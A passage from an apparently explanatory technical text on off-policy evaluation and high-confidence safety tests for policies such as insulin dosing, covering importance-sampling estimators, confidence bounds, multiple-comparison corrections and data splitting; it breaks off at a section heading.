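$$\frac{4\times50\times(-1)}{180}=-1.11$$

The estimate overstates the size of the return by 11 per cent, only because more days than expected landed in the sub-range. With 40 days inside, the estimate would be −0.89, and the new policy would look better than it is. The number of days inside has a standard deviation of about 5.8, so errors of 13 per cent are typical even when the patient's days do not vary.

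### Importance sampling with unequal support

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, devised an estimator for this situation. It discards the days outside the new range and corrects the weights of those that remain. Write μ_b for the old distribution over settings, μ for the new one and *P*ᵢ for the pair of CR and CF used on day *i*. Let *k* be the number of days inside the new range, and let *c* be the probability that a draw from the old distribution lands there. The estimate is

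$$\hat J_{US}=\frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu(P_i)}{\mu_b(P_i)}\;r(H_i)$$

The remaining days are draws from the old distribution restricted to the new range. This restriction raises the density there from μ_b to μ_b/*c*, since the total probability must still be 1. The correct ratio is therefore *c* times the ordinary one, and the correct divisor is *k*.

In the example, *c* is 1/4 and the ratio is 4, so the two cancel and the estimate is the plain mean of the 50 days inside the new range, −1. All the candidate ranges that Thomas and colleagues tested for insulin were uniform and had a quarter of the original area, so before any refinement their method simply averages the days on which the patient used a setting from the new range.

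Thomas and Brunskill prove that ordinary importance sampling is the same formula with *k*/*n*, the observed fraction of days inside, in place of *c*. This explains the 11 per cent, because the older method counts days to estimate a probability that the doctor already knows.

The new estimator is unbiased provided that at least one day falls inside the new range. If none does, the formula divides by zero, and Thomas and Brunskill define the result as 0, a choice they call arbitrary. With this convention, the estimator's average over all possible diaries is the true value multiplied by 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. When *c* = 1/4, the difference from the true value is negligible for 180 days but 13 per cent for seven. Since 0 is the best possible return for insulin, an algorithm using this convention could recommend a range because it had no data there. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by marking any range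 that contains no logged days as unsafe.

How much the new estimator helps depends on the score. For uniform ranges, the variance formulas in the paper reduce to approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{IS})=\frac{\sigma^2}{cn}+\frac{J^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{c}-1\right),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{US})\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{cn}$$

where *J* is the true expected return under the new policy and σ is the standard deviation of daily returns within the new range. With 180 days and *c* = 1/4, the two terms on the left are σ²/45 and *J*²/60. If σ is half the size of *J*, ordinary importance sampling has four times the variance, so it needs four times as many days for the same precision. But with the yes-or-no score for lows, and lows on 5 per cent of days, *J* is so close to zero that the saving is only about 4 per cent. Thomas and Brunskill also found rare cases, with *J* at or near zero, where the older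 method was slightly better.

They tested the estimator on one virtual adult in the T1DMS simulator. The old distribution was uniform over the CR and CF ranges given above. The new one was the same for CF, but for CR it was a bell-shaped curve that peaked at 11, the upper limit, and was cut off at a chosen lower limit. Raising the lower limit towards 11 narrowed the CR range and reduced *c*. For each lower limit, they generated 30 days of data 2,433 times and compared every estimate with the true expected return, calculated from a large number of simulated days.

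For narrow ranges, the variance of ordinary importance sampling approached 0.06. Thomas and Brunskill call this enormous because the best and worst settings in the whole range differed in expected return by only about 0.06. This comparison understates the problem because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the return, is about 0.24, four times the difference the doctor is trying to detect.

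The new estimator and weighted importance sampling both did much better at small *c*. Their curves almost coincided, as expected, because the two are identical when both distributions are uniform. In other experiments, which the paper mentions without showing, weighted importance sampling had lower variance when the new distribution was further from uniform. The reason to use the new estimator is therefore less its accuracy than its suitability for standard confidence intervals, which require an unbiased estimate. Weighted importance sampling does not generally give one, although *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) later derived bounds that treat its bias separately.

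The evidence comes from one virtual patient, and the researchers chose the initial range after analysing many settings. It shows that the estimator works as the algebra predicts, but gives little indication of how precise the estimates would be for other people.

No estimator of this kind works well for a very small range, because few logged days fall inside it. The Seldonian Toolkit, which uses the same method, at first let its algorithm choose the size and shape of the new range freely. The algorithm shrank the range until it contained only a few logged days, because a small enough box can always be drawn around a run of good days. A penalty on small areas did not fully solve this. The developers then set the area of the new range to a third of the original, so *c* is 1/3 and about a third of the logged days can be used to evaluate any candidate.

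### Using a wrong model of the patient

Discarding the days outside the new range also discards any information about the patient in those days' data. A model can recover some of that information, and the estimate can stay unbiased even if the model is wrong.

The simplest version needs only a constant *t*, called a *control variate*. The algorithm subtracts *t* from every return, applies importance sampling to the differences, and adds *t* back. Because the weights average 1, the subtraction and addition cancel in the long run, whatever *t* is. In the example with 50 identical days at −1, a guess of *t* = −0.9 gives −0.9 + 1.11 × (−0.1) = −1.01, an error of 1 per cent instead of 11. A bad guess can increase the error. With *t* = −3 the estimate is −0.78, though it would still be right on average over many diaries.

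For uniform ranges, a constant makes no difference to the unequal-support estimator, which has already removed the error that the constant corrects. To gain more, the algorithm needs a prediction that changes from day to day, and that is the idea of a *doubly robust* estimate. Let *s* be what is known at the start of the day, such as the planned meals, and *a* the setting drawn. For a single decision, Jiang and Li write the estimate from one day as

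$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

where *R̂*(*s*, *a*) is the model's prediction for that day at the setting used, and *V̂*(*s*) is its average prediction over the settings that the new policy would draw. The algorithm starts with the model's answer and corrects it by the model's errors on real days.

Suppose a diary has twenty days, and five of them fall in a sub-range with a quarter of the area:

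| Day inside the range | Actual return | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −1.9 | +0.6 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Mean | −1.0 | −1.6 | +0.6 |

The model's predicted returns are much too low to replace the data. But given the planned meals, it predicts an average return of −1.4 for the new range over all twenty days and −1.6 over these five, which suggests that the five days had harder meals than usual. Actual returns on the five days were 0.6 higher than predicted on average, so the doubly robust estimate is −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, compared with a plain mean of −1.0. The model's bias cancels because it lowers the twenty-day prediction and raises the correction by the same amount. The estimate still adjusts for the difficulty of the meals, and it varies far less than the plain mean because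 the prediction errors vary far less than the returns.

The estimate stays unbiased only if the weights are correct and the model was built without the days used for evaluation. Under those conditions, a model that predicted better outcomes on difficult days than on easy ones would not bias the estimate, but it would increase the variance.

Thomas and colleagues used such a model in their insulin experiments. It was a second virtual patient in T1DMS, similar to the one under treatment. The model's best values of CR and CF caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the patient under treatment, so nobody could have used it to choose doses, but it still reduced the variance of the estimates. The test was favourable because the model's equations were correct and only its parameter values were wrong. A clinic's model would also have approximate equations, so it would probably reduce the variance less.

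For several decisions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end of the episode:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here *Q̂* is the model's prediction of all the reward still to come after dose *aₜ*, and *V*ₜ₊₁ is the estimate already computed for the later steps. If the model always predicts zero, this is per-decision importance sampling. If the model is good, the bracketed term is small, so a large ratio adds less variance. But even a perfect model cannot predict chance events in the patient's response, and the ratios still multiply the errors those events cause, so the variance can remain large over a long hospital stay.

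### When nobody recorded the dosing probabilities

Hospital records show which doses clinicians gave, but not how likely they were to give them. The algorithm has to estimate those probabilities from the choices clinicians made for similar patients, so importance sampling is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

Small errors in the estimated dose probabilities compound because the ratios are multiplied together. If the estimated probability of each recorded dose is 10 per cent too low, every ratio is 11 per cent too high, and after twenty doses the weight is more than eight times what it should be. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that the accuracy of the final estimate depends strongly on how well the fitted model is calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives a dose a 20 per cent probability, clinicians choose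 it about 20 per cent of the time. On a real medical data set, neural networks could be badly calibrated. A simpler method, which looks up the most similar recorded cases and counts what clinicians did, gave better-calibrated probabilities and better estimates of new policies.

Recent work has not settled on that method. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fits a logistic regression to predict which of four treatment classes the clinician chose. To reduce variance, it also caps the weights at 10. The text describes this as a cap on the cumulative weight, but the printed formula caps each ratio separately, so twenty ratios of 1.5 would still multiply to 3,325. Capping the product would prevent this but add further bias.

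Importance sampling can give better results with estimated probabilities than with the true ones, and the 180-day diary illustrates the main reason. The true chance of landing in the sub-range is 1/4, but the observed frequency is 50/180. Using the observed frequency changes the ratio from 4 to 3.6, and 3.6 × 50/180 is exactly 1, so the error in the estimated probability cancels the chance excess in the data. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect and shows that, in the single-decision case, using estimated probabilities turns ordinary importance sampling into a doubly robust estimate.

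For sequences of decisions, they prove that the gain is reliable in large samples but comes with a bias in small ones. Their bound on the bias contains the factor *C*²ᵀ, where *C* is the largest possible ratio and *T* the length of the episode. With *C* = 1.5 and *T* = 20, that factor is about 11 million. The real bias may be far smaller than the bound, but a few hundred hospital stays are not a large sample by this standard. The main proofs also assume that the fitted family of policies includes the true one, which is doubtful if clinicians respond to things the record leaves out. The experiments used simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, not patients.

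Doubly robust estimation offers some protection here. If the algorithm estimates both the dosing probabilities and the model of the patient, the result converges to the right answer as long as either one is correct, hence the name. Both can be wrong, though, and in intensive care there is seldom a way to check. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies for intensive care, reports weighted, weighted per-decision and doubly robust estimates side by side. Agreement among the three would provide only limited reassurance, because they all use ratios against the same clinicians' policy, and a mistake in those ratios would affect every estimate.

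## From an estimate to a confidence bound

An average over 45 logged days is only an estimate of a new policy's expected auxiliary return, and another 45 days would have given a different figure. Before an algorithm can use the estimate in a safety test, it has to subtract a margin that covers most bad luck. The result is a lower confidence bound, a number *L* computed from the data *D* so that

$$\Pr\big(L(D)\le E[r'(H)\mid\theta]\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

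The bound is one-sided because an *L* that is too high may lead the algorithm to return a policy that causes more lows, while an *L* that is too low leaves the patient on the existing treatment.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) aims to compute such a bound for an untried policy. It states that earlier off-policy methods gave estimates without any measure of confidence. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), presents the task as new. Thomas and colleagues later acknowledged that Bottou and others had already put confidence intervals around similar estimates for online advertising in 2013.

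### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose 45 of 180 logged days fall inside a new range with a quarter of the original area. The auxiliary return runs from −1 for the worst possible day to 0 for a day without low glucose. The 45 days average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ is 0.05. Assume for now that the doctor knows the existing treatment's expected auxiliary return is −0.15. The new range then looks better by 0.05.

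Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

$$L=\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *X̄* is the average, *n* the number of days and *b* the width of the range that the daily values can take. It assumes that the days are independent and that the user knows *b* beforehand. Under those conditions it holds for any distribution of returns, so it gives a true guarantee.

Here *b* = 1 and *n* = 45, so the margin is √(2.996/90), or about 0.18, and the bound is −0.28. That is far below −0.15, so the algorithm returns NSF. It would do so even if all 45 days had been perfect, because the bound would then be −0.18. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the size of the improvement, the patient would need about 600 days inside the new range. At one day in four, that takes six and a half years.

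Ordinary importance sampling gives a larger margin. It uses all 180 days, but the weights go up to 4, so the weighted returns run from −4 to 0 and *b* is 4. The margin is 4 × √(2.996/360), or about 0.36. Quadrupling the range quadruples the margin, while using four times as many days only halves it. In general, the ordinary margin is larger by a factor of about 1/√*c*, where *c* is the probability that a day falls inside the new range.

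Thomas and Brunskill compared the two methods on their virtual patient, with *c* = 1/4 and 90 per cent intervals. The estimator that uses only the days inside the new range gave much narrower intervals for every length of diary. When diaries were so short that they often contained no such day, the ordinary method gave intervals that extended beyond the highest and lowest possible returns, so a doctor could learn nothing from them.

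The need for a known range can greatly increase the amount of data required. In the 2017 preprint, the auxiliary score penalises readings below 108 mg/dL in the same way as the main score and ignores higher ones. A glucose level of zero would incur a penalty of 108²/1623, or about 7.2, so without further knowledge *b* must be 7.2 in the original units. The best and worst settings in the doctor's range differed by only about 0.06 in expected primary return. If the auxiliary returns differ by a similar amount, reducing the Hoeffding margin to 0.06 would take about 21,600 days inside the new range, which would require more than two centuries of records.

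A designer can reduce *b* by capping the daily penalty, but then any low severe enough to exceed the cap counts the same as one that just reaches it. A yes-or-no score is an extreme case of this, with *b* = 1.

### Bounds that use the observed spread

Hoeffding's margin has to cover the most variable data that could fit in the range, with half the days at −1 and half at 0. That would be a standard deviation of 0.5, five times what the diary shows. An *empirical Bernstein* bound takes advantage of the difference. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, a method for choosing policies under several safety constraints, use a version that for one policy and one constraint becomes

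$$L=\bar X-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/2\delta)}{n}}-\frac{3b\,\ln(3/2\delta)}{n}$$

where *s* is the sample standard deviation. The assumptions are the same as Hoeffding's, and so is the strength of the guarantee. In the example, the term with *s* is only 0.039, but the last term is 0.227, and the total margin of 0.27 is wider than Hoeffding's. The last term shrinks faster as data accumulate. From about 113 days inside the range the Bernstein margin is the smaller one, and at 1,000 days it is 0.018 against 0.039.

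Student's *t* drops the last term:

$$L=\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and is 1.68 for 45 days. The margin is 1.68 × 0.1/√45, or about 0.025, and the bound is −0.125, which is better than −0.15, so the new range passes. If the true improvement is 0.05, the range would pass with about 95 per cent of such diaries. If the true improvement is 0.025, it would pass only half the time, because the average falls below its expected value as often as above it. With ordinary importance sampling on all 180 days, the margin would be about 0.033.

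The guarantee is only approximate, however, because it assumes that the average is normally distributed. This is nearly true for large samples whatever the distribution of the daily returns, but how large the sample must be depends on that distribution.

The *bootstrap* replaces the normal curve with the diary itself. The computer draws 45 days at random from the 45 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this several thousand times and takes the value that 5 per cent of the averages fall below:

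$$L=\text{the }\delta\text{-quantile of }\bar X^{*}_1,\dots,\bar X^{*}_B$$

where each *X̄*\* is the average of one resampled diary and *B* is the number of resamples. In the example, the margin is close to that of Student's *t*. The bootstrap can follow a lopsided distribution better, but it assumes that the recorded days are a fair picture of all the days the patient might have had. This guarantee is also approximate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) turns to bootstrap bounds because the exact ones need too much data in fields such as robotics, where trials are scarce.

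Thomas and colleagues measured how much more data a true guarantee requires in their invented job-applicant problem. The version with Student's *t* needed about 1,500 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000. The Hoeffding version never returned an unacceptable solution in 2,000 trials at each sample size, and the Student's *t* version kept its error rate below the permitted 5 per cent. However, the researchers drew the applicants' scores from normal distributions, which suit Student's *t* perfectly, whereas blood glucose is less close to normally distributed.

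### Rare, severe lows

Suppose the new range causes a severe low, scored −1, on 2 per cent of days, and the other days average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true expected return is then −0.069. The chance that 45 days contain no severe low is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 per cent.

A diary like that averages about −0.05, and its standard deviation is only 0.03 because it lacks the days that would have increased the spread. Student's *t* then gives a margin of 0.0075 and a bound of about −0.058. The true value is lower, so a bound that should fail on 5 per cent of diaries fails on about 40 per cent. If the existing treatment causes no severe lows and has an expected return of −0.065, the algorithm will approve a policy that causes severe lows. One severe low among the 45 days would have increased the standard deviation to about 0.145 and lowered the bound to −0.107.

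The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling a diary with no severe lows cannot produce one. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the patient needs about 150 days inside the new range, which requires about 600 days of records.

The problem is easier to see with a yes-or-no score. If none of the 45 days has a low, the standard deviation and the margin are both zero, and Student's *t* puts the rate of lows at exactly zero. But a patient who has lows on 6.4 per cent of days has a 5 per cent chance of having none in 45 days. Any bound that holds for every distribution must therefore be −0.064 or lower after 45 days without a low.

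This explains the last term of the Bernstein bound. An event that has probability δ of being absent from the diary can still occur at a rate of about ln(1/δ)/*n*, and each occurrence can lower the result by up to *b*. The margin must therefore include a term of order *b* ln(1/δ)/*n*, even if the recorded days vary little. Part of Hoeffding's 0.18 is unnecessary, but any guarantee that covers unrecorded events needs roughly a third of it.

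The simulated patients' returns do have such tails. Thomas and colleagues plotted the daily primary returns for 300 simulated days at each of two settings, one nearly optimal and one that caused frequent lows. Some days scored below −0.5 and did not fit on the charts, although the initial treatment's expected return was only about −0.115. A graded score gives some protection, because an unsafe setting will usually cause many mild lows as well as a few severe ones, and the diary will include the mild ones. A patient whose severe lows come without warning would not have that protection.

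### Heavy-tailed weights

In the insulin problem the weights are at most 4, but they can be far larger in longer episodes. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives an example with ten decisions, where the old policy chose every action with a probability just above 0.1. The largest weighted return is then on the order of 10¹⁰, even if the unweighted returns lie between 0 and 1.

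In the earlier example of hospital stays with twenty decisions, the maximum weight was 3,325. With returns between −1 and 0, the Hoeffding margin for a thousand such stays is about 129, while the returns span a range of only 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require 1.7 billion stays.

The 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues deals with this by truncating the weighted returns, replacing any above a threshold with the threshold itself. The method requires nonnegative returns, so an auxiliary return between −1 and 0 needs 1 added to it. Truncation can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated expected value is also a valid lower bound on the original. The algorithm applies an empirical Bernstein bound to the truncated values, and *b* is now the threshold instead of the largest possible weight. It chooses the threshold using a separate part of the data, because choosing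 it to suit the test data would invalidate the guarantee.

Truncation biases the estimate downward. Suppose all thousand stays went perfectly, so every return is 1 after the shift, and the threshold is 10. The largest weights belong to the stays that most resemble the new policy, and cutting them to 10 lowers the expected average from 1 to 0.59. Subtracting the Bernstein margin of about 0.24 leaves a bound on the new policy of about 0.35, or −0.65 on the original scale. This bound is weak, but it lies within the possible range.

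*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) takes another route. It argues against Student's *t* for such problems because the algorithm has to estimate the standard deviation from the same erratic weights as the average. For normally distributed actions the weights may have no maximum at all, which also rules out Bernstein bounds in their usual form. The alternative it proposes, based on Cantelli's inequality, needs only the average squared weight *d*₂, which the designer can often calculate from the two policies:

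$$L=\hat J-\|r'\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2}{\delta\,n}}$$

*Ĵ* is the importance sampling estimate, and ‖*r*′‖∞ is the largest absolute value of the return, which is 1 in the examples. The bound is a true guarantee as long as *d*₂ is finite. For the hospital stays, *d*₂ is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. With a thousand stays, the margin is 1.3, which is a hundredth of Hoeffding's but still wider than the whole scale. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 165,000 stays. For the 180 days of insulin treatment, *d*₂ is 4 and the margin is 0.65, nearly twice Hoeffding's. The Cantelli bound improves on Hoeffding's only when the largest weight is far greater than the typical one.

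### Betting-based and other newer bounds

Statisticians have since developed bounds that come from an imaginary game. To test whether the expected auxiliary return could be some value μ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets each day that the return will be higher than μ. In a simple version, the gambler's money after *n* days is

$$K_n(\mu)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+r'_i-\mu\big)$$

Since the returns and μ both lie between −1 and 0, no factor is negative. If μ is the true expected return, each factor averages 1, so the game is fair. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning one unit into twenty. So if the money reaches 20, the algorithm can reject that value of μ, along with every lower one, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound *L* is the value of μ at which the money comes to exactly 20.

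This bound again assumes only independent days and a known range. In the worked example, its margin is about 0.07, compared with 0.18 for Hoeffding's inequality, which would need about 280 days to match it. After 45 perfect days the bound is −0.069, close to −0.064, the best that any valid guarantee can achieve.

| Bound | Guarantee | Assumption besides independent days | Margin, 45 days | Margin, 1,000 days |
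|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | True | Known range | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| Empirical Bernstein | True | Known range | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Betting, fixed stake | True | Known range | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| Student's *t* | Approximate | Normally distributed average | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Bootstrap | Approximate | Recorded days are representative | about 0.025 | about 0.005 |

The margins are for a standard deviation of 0.1, a range of 1 and δ = 0.05. With the betting bound, the new range in the example would still fail, since −0.10 − 0.07 is below −0.15. But showing an improvement of 0.05 would take only about 68 days inside the range, or nine months of records, which a real patient could provide. Hoeffding's bound would require six and a half years of records. With a fixed stake, the betting bound's margin stops shrinking at about half the variance, here 0.005, so practical versions adjust the stake as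 the data come in.

The betting bound is also *anytime-valid*. If the game is fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. So a doctor could check the diary every morning and change the treatment as soon as the bound allows it. With Hoeffding's inequality or Student's *t*, as given above, the doctor has to choose the number of days beforehand, because each extra look is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck.

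In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derived a lower confidence bound for weighted importance sampling in problems with one decision per episode, such as choosing CR and CF for the day. In their tests on synthetic and real data, the bound was tighter than its main competitors and led to better choices of policy. It would add little to the insulin experiments, because their uniform ranges reduce the weighted estimate to a plain average, to which the standard bounds already apply.

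Approximate bounds are still in use. Cho and colleagues offer both a finite-sample version of their method and one whose guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. They recommend the second for its performance, arguing that finite-sample bounds are often too conservative in practice.

### Comparing with an uncertain baseline

So far the existing treatment's expected return of −0.15 has been a known number. In reality the algorithm has to estimate that too.

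Thomas and colleagues compute an upper bound for the behaviour policy and a lower bound for the new one, and accept the new policy only if its lower bound is at least as high. Either bound can fail, so they must share δ. With one candidate, each bound gets 0.025, and with more candidates each share is smaller. Suppose the 180 days average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Student's *t* gives an upper bound of −0.15 + 0.022 = −0.128 for the existing treatment. The lower bound for the new range is −0.10 − 0.030 = −0.130. The candidate narrowly fails, although it passed when the baseline was a known number. With Hoeffding's inequality, the two margins add up to 0.30, so the algorithm would reject even a policy that eliminated lows completely.

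This comparison is stricter than it needs to be, because it allows for the worst luck in both averages at once. The 45 days inside the new range also belong to the 180, so a run of good days raises both averages and partly cancels out. A bound on the *difference* between the policies takes account of this. For a new range that covers a quarter of the old one, the old policy's expected return is a quarter of the average inside plus three quarters of the average outside, so

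$$E[r'(H)\mid\theta]-E[r'(H)\mid\theta_0]=\tfrac34\,(J_{\text{in}}-J_{\text{out}})$$

where *J*ᵢₙ and *J*ₒᵤₜ are the expected returns inside and outside the new range. In the example, the 135 days outside average −0.167 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The estimated difference is 0.05, and Student's *t* for two samples gives a margin of about 0.025. The lower bound on the difference is 0.025, above zero, and the new range passes comfortably. From the same diary, two separate bounds give NSF and a bound on the difference gives a new treatment.

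Cho and colleagues apply the same idea to weighted data in general. For each record, they subtract the weighted outcome under the baseline policy from the weighted outcome under the new one, then bound the average of these differences. Their baseline does not have to be the policy that produced the data, so a hospital could compare a proposal with an official guideline instead of its own past practice. But both outcomes then carry weights, and the possible range of the difference doubles, which widens the finite-sample bound.

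Two separate bounds would also be harder to compute in that situation. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* points out that the 2015 bound gives only lower limits and cannot simply be reused for upper limits. Truncation lowers the average, which is harmless for a lower limit but makes an upper limit too low. This problem does not arise when the baseline is the behaviour policy itself, since its episodes need no weights.

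The simplest approach is to compare the candidate policy's return with a fixed threshold. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, lets the user choose this threshold. Only the candidate's return is uncertain, so the algorithm can use all of δ to bound that return.

A threshold that is itself an old estimate needs more care, because the margin covers only the error in the candidate's average. Suppose the doctor takes the −0.15 from 45 days in last year's diary, with the same standard deviation of 0.15, and treats it as exact. If the new policy is in fact no better than the old one, Student's *t* will pass it about 18 per cent of the time instead of 5. The errors in the two years' averages are independent, so they do not cancel.

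## Choosing a candidate and testing it

A confidence bound at δ = 0.05 fails on at most 5 per cent of diaries, provided that someone chooses the policy before looking at the diary. A search breaks this condition because it uses the diary to choose the policy, which favours policies whose results were high by chance. Suppose a doctor compares 27 ranges of CR and CF, each with 45 logged days, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a true expected auxiliary return of −0.15. Each average then has a standard error of 0.015. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 27 averages will typically be about two standard errors, or 0.03, too high. The Student's *t* margin for a single policy is only 0.025, so the bound for the range with the highest average will usually be wrong.

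By the calculation used earlier for twenty settings, 27 slightly unsafe ranges would give about a 75 per cent chance that at least one passes. Real ranges overlap and share their lucky days, which lowers this figure by an amount that is hard to work out. The *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, makes the calculation unnecessary:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one of } l \text{ bounds fails})\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{l}\Pr(\text{bound } i \text{ fails})$$

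If each of the *l* bounds fails with probability at most δ/*l*, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ, however much the ranges overlap.

### A short list fixed in advance

The insulin algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, Algorithm 12 in the 2017 preprint, applies the union bound directly. It takes a list of *l* candidates as input. In the insulin experiments, the candidates were 27 ranges of various shapes and positions, which an automatic tiling procedure laid out within the doctor's range.

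The algorithm compares each candidate with the behaviour policy using the two separate bounds described earlier, but computes every bound at δ/(*l* + 1). In one place the preprint's text has δ/*l*, which leaves none of δ for the behaviour policy's bound. The algorithm removes every candidate that fails and returns the remaining one with the highest estimated primary return, or NSF if none remain.

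The final choice needs no further correction, because all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. A doctor could even replace the algorithm's choice with another candidate that passed the test, and the guarantee would still hold. However, the chosen candidate's estimated primary return is too high on average, and the algorithm puts no bound on it.

With 27 candidates, each bound gets an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The Student's *t* margin for 45 days grows from 0.025 to about 0.046. The margin for the existing treatment, with 180 days and a standard deviation of 0.15, is about 0.033. A candidate must look better than the existing treatment by 0.079, compared with 0.052 if there were only one candidate. Showing a true improvement of 0.05 even half the time would take about 430 days of the patient's records, compared with about 195 for a single candidate.

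Ten times as many candidates would raise the margin only from 0.046 to about 0.058. But a smaller share of δ for each bound also makes the algorithm rely on the extreme tail of the normal curve, where the approximation behind Student's *t* is least accurate. If the data include occasional severe lows, the true failure rate of each bound could be several times 0.0018. Thomas and colleagues consider the method suitable mainly for a user who has a few ideas about how to improve the treatment.

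The union bound also makes the full correction for every candidate, even when the candidates are nearly the same. If the 27 ranges were identical, only one bound could be wrong. Cho and colleagues use a correction called *sup-t* that accounts for this overlap. It estimates from the data how the candidates' errors are correlated, simulates many sets of errors with that correlation, and widens the margins just enough to cover the worst error in 95 per cent of the sets. For heavily overlapping ranges the margin would be well below 0.046, but the guarantee is only approximate.

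### Splitting the diary

A list doesn't work if the algorithm has to search every possible range. The algorithm can instead divide the data, using one part to propose a single candidate and the other to test it. Thomas and colleagues call these steps *candidate selection* and the *safety test*.

Because the test days play no part in the choice, the candidate is a fixed policy as far as they are concerned, and an ordinary bound at the full δ applies. In Algorithm 11 of the preprint, the candidate θ_c passes if

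$$\bar g_2(\theta_c)+\frac{s_2(\theta_c)}{\sqrt{n_2}}\;t_{1-\delta,\,n_2-1}\ \le\ 0$$

where *ḡ*₂ and *s*₂ are the average and standard deviation of the daily estimates of *g* in the test part, and *n*₂ is their number. The guarantee follows in one line. The algorithm can return an unsafe policy only if *g*(θ_c) is above zero while its upper bound is at or below zero, so the bound must have failed, which happens with probability at most δ.

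Nothing in this argument depends on how the candidate was chosen. Candidate selection could use a wrong model of the patient or the doctor's intuition, and a bad choice would lead to NSF instead of a violation. The aim of candidate selection is therefore to find a policy that is good on the main objective and also likely to pass. Algorithm 11 maximises the estimated primary objective on the first part of the data, subject to

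$$\bar g_1(\theta)+2\,\frac{s_1(\theta)}{\sqrt{n_2}}\;t_{1-\delta,\,n_2-1}\ \le\ 0$$

This predicts the result of the test. The average and standard deviation come from the first part of the data, but the margin uses *n*₂, the number of observations in the test. The factor of 2 adds slack because the search favours policies that were lucky in the first part, and their luck will not carry over to the second. Without it, many candidates would narrowly pass the forecast and then fail the test.

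No theory fixes the size of this factor. Thomas and colleagues double the margin when they use Student's *t*, but multiply it by only about 1.4 when they use Hoeffding's inequality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same design to training language models. They add a margin for the small batches used in training, multiplied by 4, and another for the coming test, multiplied by 2. They chose these multipliers because they worked well. All 30 of their repeated runs produced a candidate that passed the test and proved safe. With δ = 0.1 this is encouraging but weak evidence, since a true failure rate of 9 per cent would also give 30 runs without a failure about 6 per cent of the time.

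#### How much data to keep for the test

More data for choosing makes it likelier that the algorithm picks a good candidate, and more data for testing makes it likelier that a good candidate passes. Suppose that one of the 27 ranges is better than the existing treatment by 0.05, that the other 26 are no better, and that the doctor knows the existing treatment's expected return. The algorithm proposes the range with the best average in the first part of a 180-day diary. If errors are independent across ranges, the approximate results are:

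| Design | Days per range for choosing | Days per range for testing | Test margin | Chance that the better range passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 20/80 | 9 | 36 | 0.028 | 30% |
| Split 50/50 | about 22 | about 22 | 0.036 | 47% |
| Split 80/20 | 36 | 9 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Short list, no split | 45 | 45 | 0.046 | 61% |

The 20/80 split has the smallest margin, but nine days are too few to tell the better range from 26 others. With an 80/20 split, the algorithm usually proposes the right range and then fails to prove it safe. In this example the short list does best despite its wider margin, because it uses every day both to choose and to test.

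The preprint's regression algorithms use 20% of the data to choose a candidate and 80% to test it. In the grade-prediction study, that 20% is more than 8,000 records, which is plenty for choosing. The Seldonian Toolkit's insulin example keeps half of the days for the safety test.

#### Why the test can only happen once

After a candidate fails, testing another on the same days gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass, and the algorithm now has some information about those days from the failed test. With five independent attempts at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is about 23 per cent. Randomly splitting the same diary again and rerunning the algorithm has the same effect, as does changing a setting until something passes. A clinic can make five attempts if it decides on that number beforehand and tests each candidate at δ/5.

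### Selecting from all the data with added noise

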